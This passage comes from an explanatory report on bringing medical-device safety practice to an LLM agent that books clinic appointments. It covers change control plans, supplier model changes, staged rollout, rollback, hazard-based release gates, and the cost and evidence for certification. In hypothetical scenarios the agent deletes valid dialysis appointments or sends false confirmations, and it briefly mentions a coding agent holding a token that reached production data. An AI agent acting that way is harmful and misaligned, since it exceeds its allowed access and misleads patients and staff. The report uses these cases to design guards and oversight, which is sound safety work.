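If the maker breaks the plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and could seize it or seek a court order. The FDA authorizes the plan for a specific version of the device, so after a significant change outside the plan, the maker must have the plan authorized again for the modified device before using it for future updates. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), reports that the August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for decisions about such changes.

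The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not if the provider defined the change during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

### An update to a lung-scan program

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyzes CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. On November 7, the FDA (2025) cleared a change control plan that lets Imvaria change the model's architecture, add training data and add inputs such as the patient's age. Every new version must be at least "non-inferior", meaning no worse than a set margin allows. In its letter, the FDA also reminds Imvaria that it must review, approve and document design changes whether or not they need a submission.

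Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report the first update. The team includes Imvaria's chief executive. Version 2 adds age, sex and a breathing test to the scan, and Imvaria had fixed the margin in advance at 10 percentage points. Both versions analyzed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
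|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients whom it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met the criterion easily. Its improvement was three more correct results in each group, which could be chance, and a version that was really a few points worse might also have passed. The test used the same 300 patients as the study behind the original authorization, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a new external validation. The booking company has the same problem whenever it tests another version on the same 300 scenarios.

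Imvaria kept version 1 for patients without a breathing test, who made up 29 of the 300. An update can therefore leave the old version in use for cases where the new version's required data is missing.

Few AI medical devices have predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The second study counted far fewer devices per year, which may explain part of the gap. Outsiders can't always see what a plan contains. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 72% of the 43 plans publicly covered all four elements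 that Dabek and colleagues looked for. Dabek and colleagues couldn't identify why more makers don't use the plans.

### A plan for the booking agent

The booking company could write its own change control plan on one page. The plan below applies only while the agent does the same kinds of tasks for the same kinds of clinics as it does now. The numbers are invented.

| Change | Who may release it | What must happen first |
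|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording, except instructions about deletions, merges or recurring appointments | The gate alone | All 300 scenarios run with no lost appointment and no false confirmation; the overall pass rate is within two points of both version 41 and the live version |
| Return to an earlier version | The gate alone | The pipeline confirms that the old version still works with the current database and guards |
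| Prompt instructions about deletions, merges or recurring appointments | A named person outside the product team | The tests for prompt wording, plus 300 scenarios that the developers haven't seen |
| New model version from the supplier | The same person | The same 600 scenarios, a recheck of the grader and a staged rollout |
| New grader, threshold, severity label or waiver | The same person | A written reason; for a grader, a test on known violations; for a waiver, an expiry date |
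| New tool, permission or key; any change to the guards, backups or alarms | Nobody, until the team has reopened the hazard analysis | New unsafe commands traced, guards retested and the safety case updated |
| New kind of clinic or task, such as answering medical questions | Nobody, until the team has reopened the hazard analysis | The same, plus scenarios for the new work |

A change that fits two rows takes the stricter route. The company reopens the hazard analysis if a change fits none of the rows, or if live use leads to a harm or near miss that the analysis didn't include. If a version misses a criterion, the company records the result and doesn't ship it. It may run the tests again only after finding a fault in the pipeline itself.

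Any sentence in the prompt can affect any task, so the first row is acceptable only because the guards limit deletions, a deadline alarm catches sessions that the agent fails to move, and approved templates limit what the agent tells patients. A company without these protections should send every prompt edit to a person. The gate still limits how often the guards must act. If the grader caught every failure, a version that sent harmful deletions in 2% of tasks would pass 300 independent tests only about once in 430 attempts (0.98^300).

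### When the supplier changes the model

Device makers also depend on software they didn't write. IEC 62304 calls it software of unknown provenance (SOUP) if it is generally available and nobody developed it for the medical device, or if adequate records of its development don't exist. A rented language model would fit this definition. Some of the duties are much harder to meet for a model than for an ordinary code library:

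| Duty under IEC 62304 | Ordinary library | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Record the exact version | The version number identifies a file | A dated version name helps, but a general name may lead to a different model next month |
| State what the component must do (classes B and C) | The maker lists the functions it uses | The company can list unacceptable actions, but hardly every correct one |
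| Review the supplier's list of known faults (classes B and C) | Many suppliers publish one | Safety reports describe general weaknesses, not faults in handling appointments |
| Plan for upgrades and obsolescence | The maker can keep the old file | The old model disappears when the provider withdraws it |

The last duty is the hardest. A device maker that doesn't trust a new library can usually keep the old one, at least for a while. But if the booking company's provider gives 60 days' notice and the new model fails the gate, the company can't stay on version 41 after day 60. It should test a second model in advance, or prepare a reduced mode in which the agent only suggests changes and the staff make them. It could also use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy, but it would then have to run the model itself and decide when to replace it.

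A provider may also change the software around the model without changing the model's name. IEC 62304's process starts with a change request, which nobody at the company would file for a change they didn't know about. The nightly test run can reveal a large shift in behavior, which the company should then treat as a new model version.

### Reporting incidents after release

Regulators don't expect approval to catch everything, so makers must report what goes wrong. An American medical device maker normally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. If the maker has to act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, it has five working days to report.

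For automated vehicles, NHTSA's standing order on crashes, as amended in 2025, gave companies five days to report the most serious ones, such as those in which someone died or a pedestrian was hit. It applied if the automation had been active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by having the car hand over control at the last moment. The booking company should likewise count a failure against the agent even if the agent passed the task to a person just before the deadline.

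Incident reports are poor at revealing slow decline. *AEGIS*, a paper proposing a system for monitoring medical AI, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation because such degradation isn't a reportable event. If the booking agent's error rate in merging patient records rises from 0.5% to 2% over six months, the errors may not look like an incident on any single day. The company would have to measure the rate, for example by having a person check a random sample of merges every week.

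### Staged rollout and monitoring

In a staged rollout, a team gives a new version a small share of the work and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. If version 42 gets 5% of the booking agent's tasks, it handles 50 tasks a day. Suppose it fails in 1% of tasks and the monitoring catches every failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 39% on the first day (1 − 0.99^50) and reaches 95% after six days. Over those six days, the company should expect three failures, compared with 60 in a full release.

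Rarer faults take much longer to find. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the company would need about 60 days at this share, but a team that ships every week would have replaced the version long before then. Near misses can give an earlier warning. The company could stop the rollout if the guards refuse more deletions per 1,000 tasks from version 42 than from version 41.

The company also has to choose which clinics get version 42 first. Starting with dermatology clinics puts fewer patients in serious danger, but it reveals little about how the agent handles recurring dialysis sessions. The company could first run version 42 on the dialysis units' live tasks in a shadow deployment, where its commands aren't executed, and compare those commands with version 41's. The comparison works well only until the two versions differ. If only version 42 issues a command to move an appointment, the next database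 query will return a calendar that doesn't include the move.

### Why rollback doesn't undo an action

Automatic rollback returns a system to an earlier version when monitoring detects a problem, so the team needs an exact record of that version. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for software that coordinates clinical care, keeps change logs and rollback handles for this purpose. The booking company could roll back whenever the guards block three deletions within an hour.

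Rollback restores the model version, prompt, tools and permissions, but not anything the agent has already changed. Suppose version 42 starts deleting valid appointments at 2:00 a.m. through a route that the guards don't cover, an alarm sounds at 2:05, and version 41 is back at 2:06. The appointments are still missing, and version 41 reads the damaged calendar as correct, so it may offer the empty dialysis slots to other patients.

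Restoring the database is a separate job. If the company loads the midnight backup, it recovers the deleted appointments but loses every booking made since midnight. A log that stores each record before the agent changes it would let engineers reverse only the agent's changes. Even then, they can't take back a cancellation message that a patient has read. If the patient stays home, the session is lost even though the calendar is correct again.

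The company should therefore pause the agent, restore the appointments, and call the patients who received wrong messages before it rolls back to version 41. It should also delay deletions and cancellation messages for longer than it usually takes to notice a fault.

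## Which elements could agent developers adopt?

The booking company can adopt individual elements of safety engineering alongside its present gate, without seeking full certification. Most of these elements fit into the repository that already holds the agent's prompt and tests.

### Ten elements and their cost

The table below gives rough estimates for the booking company. The nearest published figure is the 26 engineer hours that one STPA took, and the other counts of days are guesses.

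Suppose an engineer's day costs €1,000 and an incident with lost appointments costs the company €100,000, not counting the harm to patients. An element that takes d days of an engineer's time a year then pays for itself if it prevents one such incident every 100/d years.

| Element | Artefact | Owner | Days a year | What it must catch to be worth it | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
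| Hazard log | List of hazards, unsafe commands and constraints | A named engineer, with help from a clinic | 5 | A route to lost appointments that no test covered, every 20 years | A model can suggest entries, but people must judge them |
| Consequence tiers | One line per agent, with its tier and the reason | Head of engineering | 1 | A powerful agent under weak checks, every 100 years | A script can flag new permissions |
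| Guards | Database rules, restricted keys, delayed deletion, separate backups | Engineers outside the agent's team | 20 | A harmful command, every 5 years | Yes, once people have built and tested them |
| Traceability | Link from each hazard to its tests, guards or drills | The agent's team | 4 | A hazard that nobody tests, every 25 years | Yes, the build can fail on a missing link |
| Grader qualification | Labeled traces and a measured miss rate | A tester who doesn't tune the agent | 10 | A failure that the grader used to pass, every 10 years | The runs, but not the labels |
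| Stated confidence | Upper limit on the failure rate in every gate report | The agent's team | 1 | A release based on too few runs, every 100 years | Yes |
| Recorded waivers | Exceptions with a reason, an expiry date and an independent signature | A person outside the product team | 2 | An exception that has become dangerous, every 50 years | The expiry, but not the signature |
| Short safety case | Two pages of claims, evidence and open doubts | Head of engineering, with an outside reviewer | 5 | A claim without evidence, every 20 years | The evidence, but not the argument |
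| Change plan | One page on who may release which change | Head of engineering | 2 | A risky change that the gate alone would have shipped, every 50 years | Yes, it can send each change to the right person |
| Incident feedback | Record linking each live failure to a hazard and a new test | The engineer on call | 10 | A repeat of an earlier failure, every 10 years | The alarms and replays, but not the diagnosis |

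All ten elements together take 60 days a year, about a quarter of one engineer's time, and have to prevent one incident every 20 months to break even. The separate figures for each element are slightly too favorable, because two elements can't both be credited with preventing the same incident. If the guards already stop nearly every bad deletion, there are fewer left for the change plan to catch. But the calculation also assigns no cost to a patient's missed dialysis. If an incident cost a total of €1 million, the ten elements would have to prevent only one about every 17 years.

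A company with only a week to spare should start with the hazard log, because the guards, the tests and the safety case all refer to it.

### From "no critical findings" to named hazards

The booking agent's current rule blocks a release if any finding is "critical" or "high". The rewritten policy starts from the two hazards in the earlier analysis, H1 and H2, and adds two more. H3 is that a clinic or patient relies on a false message about a booking. H4 is that the calendar shows a session at a unit that can't carry it out, for example because its machine has broken down.

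| | "No critical findings" | Policy tied to hazards |
|---|---|---|
| H1: the calendar lacks an appointment that a patient is due to attend | Block if the failed check has the right label | Block if a fixed rule finds a valid appointment missing after any run, or if the database guard lets through a harmful deletion in its own tests |
| H2: the company can't restore missing appointments in time | No check | Block if the last successful restore drill is over 90 days old, or if a scan finds a key within the agent's reach that can delete production storage or backups |
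| H3: somebody relies on a false message | Block if the failed check has the right label | Hold if the grader reports a false message; block if a person confirms it |
| H4: a session stands at a unit that can't carry it out | No check | Block if the deadline alarm stays silent in any test |
| Findings tied to no hazard, such as clumsy messages | Ship with any number of "low" findings | Hold if the pass rate is more than two points below version 41 or the live version |
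| Unfinished runs | Ship, if a crash produces no finding | Hold until all 300 runs have finished |
| Exceptions | A developer adds the finding to the baseline | A named person outside the team signs, with a reason and an expiry date; none for H1 or H2 |
| What a pass report contains | "Passed" | "No appointment lost in 300 runs. At 95% confidence, the agent loses appointments in under 1% of tasks, or ten a day. The guards must stop the rest." |

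The two rules give different results in ordinary cases. The old rule could miss a wiped calendar with the message "expected 214 appointments, found 0" for lack of a label, but H1 doesn't require one. The old rule also allows a version that passes all 300 scenarios to ship even if somebody has left a key to the backups on the agent's machine.

"Hold" means that a person must look before anything ships. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, defines a gate with the same three outcomes and sends inconclusive results to manual review instead of blocking them. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a later stage of the platform that Maiorano tested. The release rule requires three layers of tests to pass, but only the first is an automatic gate in the pipeline. The results of the other two go to the people who decide whether to release.

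*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a similar order of decisions for driverless cars. Some failures end the evaluation at once. If none of these occurs, the testers weigh the likelihood and severity of the remaining failures against a tolerable level of risk. The policy likewise ends the evaluation over a lost appointment but weighs clumsy messages by their likelihood and severity.

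The fullest public example of a hazard-based release decision comes from the driverless taxi company Waymo. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate version, including cybersecurity, predicted collisions compared with human drivers, and behavior near pedestrians and cyclists. One criterion covers cars that stop where they shouldn't or get stranded. It corresponds to H4, because in both cases the harm comes from something the system fails to do. Another criterion assesses high-severity scenarios and takes into account how often the company still discovers new ones. The booking company could likewise track how often live use adds a hazard to its log, since a log that grows every month is far from complete.

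Favarò and colleagues argue that no single method covers every risk, and that nobody can yet add the risks up into one number, so reviewers judge the twelve results together. Because they publish no thresholds, an outsider can't tell how strict the criteria are. Waymo's safety case covers the release process rather than each version separately. Waymo argues that applying the process consistently will keep every release acceptably safe. This approach would suit a company that ships every week, because it could write the argument once and supply new evidence with each version.

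### Three tiers of agents

Few agents need all ten elements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the scope of what it can do. A team can turn these criteria into tiers by asking how bad the worst plausible mistake would be and whether somebody could undo it in time.

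| Worst plausible mistake | Staff can undo it in time | Staff can't undo it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance or a small loss | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Serious loss of money, data or privacy | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| Serious injury or death | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

The team should rate the agent as if it had no guards. Otherwise a good guard would lower the tier, the lower tier would no longer require the guard, and somebody could remove it to save money.

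| Tier | Example | Elements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent that drafts release notes for an engineer to edit | Consequence tier, stated confidence, incident feedback |
| 2 | A refund agent whose payments go out overnight, so staff can cancel them first | The same, plus hazard log, guards, traceability, recorded waivers and change plan |
| 3 | The booking agent; a coding agent that can reach production data | All ten |

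A tier 2 team should also qualify its grader if a language model alone decides whether a run passed. For tier 1, the old severity gate is good enough.

An agent's tier depends on both the agent and its setting, so it can change without a new release. The coding agent at PocketOS would have looked like tier 1 or 2 to anyone who thought it could reach only the staging environment, but the token put it in tier 3. A team can lower an agent's tier by permanently removing some of its powers. For example, the agent could be allowed only to propose changes, as long as staff read the proposals before making the changes themselves.

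### What transfers badly

Integrity levels are too strong a claim for a language model because, as *Software Safety Arguments* points out, they don't necessarily rest on a measured result even for ordinary software. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests a more modest measure, which is to cap catastrophic events in simulation at, for example, 0.1% of runs. For the booking agent, that cap would still allow one catastrophe a day. It makes more sense to publish the measured limit for the agent and set the demanding target for the guard.

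Agent developers should not adopt structural code coverage, because one harmless task runs almost all of a language model's code. They could instead track the percentage of unsafe commands in the hazard log that have a test, a guard or a drill. Waymo similarly tracks the percentage of its planned safety analyses that it has finished. The figure can still mislead, because it leaves out hazards that nobody listed.

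The company also cannot completely specify every function of an agent that takes requests in plain language. It can do so for the guards, but it will have to rely on ordinary quality tests to assess the agent's everyday usefulness.

### Cost and delay

The obvious objection is that certification is slow and expensive, and that agent developers would import both problems. The evidence for the premise is good. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices and Regulation (EU)2017/746* (2025) reports what manufacturers paid for one type of quality-system certificate:

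| | Full cost to the manufacturer | Fees alone |
|---|---|---|
| First certificate | €641,878 | €43,417 |
| Most recent certificate | €882,988 | €48,968 |
| Upkeep per year | €73,244 | €23,469 |

For a new certificate, fees made up less than a tenth of the cost. The rest went on items such as technical documentation, clinical data and staff. The averages are uncertain because only 25 manufacturers reported the cost of a first certificate and 56 reported the cost of the latest, and the two kinds of figure come from different surveys.

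Preparing an application takes 6 to 12 months, according to Cernescu and Loh (2025), and IPN's *EU Survey Highlights Certification Bottlenecks Under MDR and IVDR* reports that getting a new certificate takes 12 to 18 months with most notified bodies. Over the combined 18 to 30 months, a company that ships weekly would release 78 to 130 versions. *MDR Burden Weighs on Digital Health Manufacturers* notes that the requirements can be especially demanding for software developers, whose products may need frequent updates.

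For cars, *ISO 26262 Functional Safety* (2024) lists longer development and higher cost among the main obstacles to compliance. The figures for aviation are second-hand. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, reports that fully certifying a complex system at the highest level costs $25 million or more and typically takes at least five years, with programmers finishing 3 to 12 lines of code a day. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) reports that changing a single line of aircraft software can cost millions of dollars.

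These costs can hurt patients as well as companies. A study for the Commission found that more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product range and 17% had stopped making devices entirely, according to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment*. The Commission says it can't yet estimate how much the rules alone have reduced the supply of devices. Still, a safer agent can't help patients by rescheduling their appointments when a doctor falls ill if it is never released.

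Most of the money and time spent on certification goes on proving compliance to an outsider, which the ten elements mostly avoid. They would cost €60,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of the cost of a first certificate but nearly as much as the yearly upkeep of one. They also needn't delay most releases, because under the change plan ordinary prompt edits only have to pass the automated gate. The drawback is that nobody outside the company checks most of the work.

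### Does compliance reduce harm?

A harder objection to answer is that there is little evidence of whether safety standards work. Graydon and Holloway reach this conclusion about IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the aviation software standard DO-178C in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, written at NASA. Aviation's good safety record doesn't show that DO-178C works, because careful developers might build safe software without it. The National Research Council had already written in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that existing certification schemes had "a mixed record" and that some were counterproductive.

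*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), on the predecessor of DO-178C, noted that nobody had yet ascribed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software did what its specification required. Graydon and Holloway had warned that most such standards check whether software meets its specification more than whether the specified behavior is safe.

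Reports of serious incidents with medical devices rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, but the Commission couldn't tell in its evaluation whether the devices had changed or only the reporting.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) provides the best comparative evidence for stricter approval. The study covered 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that the EU approved between 2005 and 2010, when its requirements were generally looser than the American ones. Of the devices approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. Adjusted for factors such as device type and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

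This supports the view that demanding more evidence before approval keeps some bad products away from patients, but doesn't prove it. Makers chose where to apply first, and those with riskier devices may have preferred the easier route. Alerts and recalls are also only a proxy for injuries, and the study compared whole approval systems, not functional safety standards.

Graydon and Holloway list four things people may mean when they say that a standard works. It may limit the uncertainty about a system's safety, prevent particular known mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the power to insist on a safer design. A company that adopts the elements voluntarily does not get the last benefit, because no certifier can refuse its release. The case for preventing particular mistakes is much stronger, because it is clear without a study of standards that a database rule stops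 the deletions it covers.

Agent developers could also run the experiment that aviation lacks. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* proposes having teams verify existing software to each of the standard's levels and comparing the defects they find with the effort they spend. Such a trial takes a lot of expert labor. The booking company could run a version that needs less by planting 50 known faults across the prompt, permissions and backups, and recording which of its ten elements catches each one. An element that catches nothing over several rounds would be a candidate for removal. The paper warns that people who make such cuts without knowing why a standard works may drop the part that matters. Planting faults would reduce that danger, but only for failures that somebody thought to plant.

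### False alarms

More checks mean more false alarms, and engineers learn to ignore a gate that is often wrong. This problem predates language models. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (2022) describes false alarms as a lasting barrier to the use of tools that scan code for bugs. Many of the warnings are correct but concern things developers don't care to fix, such as style.

In *AI in the Pipeline*, Rao (2025) describes using a language model as a reviewer in his own build pipeline. It recommended removing an "unused" import that the code plainly used, and it reported a breaking change that hadn't happened. Build times rose from about 8 minutes to between 18 and 22, and reviewers felt obliged to deal with every comment. Rao moved the model out of the critical path, checked its claims with conventional tools and marked as advisory any that the tools couldn't confirm. After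 that he found it useful, and one of its suggested tests exposed a real bug. This is one engineer's account, and it gives no count of false alarms before and after the changes.

Pan's blog post *AI as a CI/CD Gate* recommends keeping hard blocks for a few serious, unambiguous problems with a false alarm rate below 5%, and reporting other findings as comments. Pan would run a new gate in advisory mode for 30 days and let it block only if developers act on more than 30% of its findings. These thresholds are rules of thumb with little supporting evidence, but the fixed trial period is a good idea because it keeps the gate from staying advisory forever.

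The 5% needs care when a gate combines many runs. If the booking company wants to block at most 5% of faultless versions, and any one of 300 independent runs can block, then the false alarm rate per run, f, must satisfy

1 − (1 − f)^300 ≤ 0.05

which gives f ≤ 0.00017, or about one false alarm in 5,800 runs. A fixed rule that counts appointments might manage this. A model grader almost certainly won't, and for this reason the rewritten policy holds a release when the grader reports a false message and blocks it only after a person has read the trace. Somebody has to do that reading. If the grader raises a false alarm in 1% of runs, it will produce about three traces per release, which is a few minutes' work. At 10% it would be thirty, and the reader would soon start to skim.

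### Paperwork and continuous assurance

Writing documentation can also take time away from the engineering it describes. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) calls the usual way of writing safety cases manual, expensive and error-prone. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019), which draws on expert interviews and a comparison of two standards, reports that practitioners are often dissatisfied with what certification gives them for the effort. The Nimrod's safety case shows that a hazard can remain open despite extensive documentation.

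Keeping the booking company's case to two pages helps, but weekly releases would still put it out of date. Safety-critical industries have the same problem as they move to faster releases. *ACCESS* (2024) reports that engineers mostly trace the effects of a change on a safety case by hand. Safety experts quoted in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023) said there were "no effective mechanisms for managing change" in safety cases.

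Researchers have borrowed from continuous integration. *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe* (2016) proposed storing the safety analysis like source code and generating tests from it, so that a developer who changed the product without updating the analysis would break the build. In *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021), Zeller of Siemens adds that the pipeline would have to generate tests of the safety mechanisms and maintain the safety argument. Each development cycle would then produce the documents an independent assessor needs.

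*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) shows how part of this could work. It expresses every piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula, so that software can search the safety case for evidence that a change has invalidated. Its example is the emergency braking of a driverless factory vehicle. For the booking agent, the evidence for claim 1 would become "300 finished runs of the current version, no appointment lost", and a new prompt would invalidate it until the runs were repeated. The evidence for claim 4 would be "a successful restore drill in the last 90 days", which would expire automatically.

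Other tools limit how much of an assurance case must be redone after a change. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a way to update a case for automated driving incrementally, redoing only the parts that a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method that labels each piece of evidence with the cost of producing it again, so that engineers can decide what to renew first. These methods will save less work for an agent, because one prompt edit can invalidate the evidence from every scenario. The evidence from guard tests and restore drills would usually remain valid.

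Results from real products are scarcer. *Towards Regulatory-Compliant MLOps* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2021) describes Oravizio, a certified program that estimates the risks of hip and knee replacements. Its developers build and test in short iterations. Authorized people carry out the final checks and decide on each release, while development of the next version continues. The machine-learning part of the first version still involved a lot of manual work. Granlund and colleagues then designed a pipeline that retrains the model inside the hospital's restricted network, compares it with the last accepted version and writes the validation report automatically. They don't report how much time it saves.

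*Implementing Modern CI in an Embedded Medical Project* (2019), a Siemens Healthineers talk at DevOps World, announces significantly faster release cycles under IEC 62304 but gives no figures. *DevOps in an ISO 13485 Regulated Environment* (2020), a review of medical device development, found successful examples but little research. *Towards Automated Continuous Security Compliance* (2024) still described continuous security compliance as under-researched. So the industry has shown that pipelines can collect evidence under regulation, but nobody seems to have measured whether this makes the products safer.

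Newer work continues safety assurance after release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system whose safety case relies on a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) assign a confidence level to each claim in a safety argument and update it from live data. Confidence grows while no violations occur and drops promptly when one does. They chose a quick reaction over an exact statistical calculation, and they have tested the method only in simulation, on a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks.

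The booking company could do something similar with its five claims, provided it counts the right events. Ten days without incident provide 10,000 tasks' worth of evidence for claim 1 if the monitoring catches every harmful deletion the agent attempts. They provide no evidence for claim 2 if the agent attempted no such deletions, because the guard had nothing to stop.
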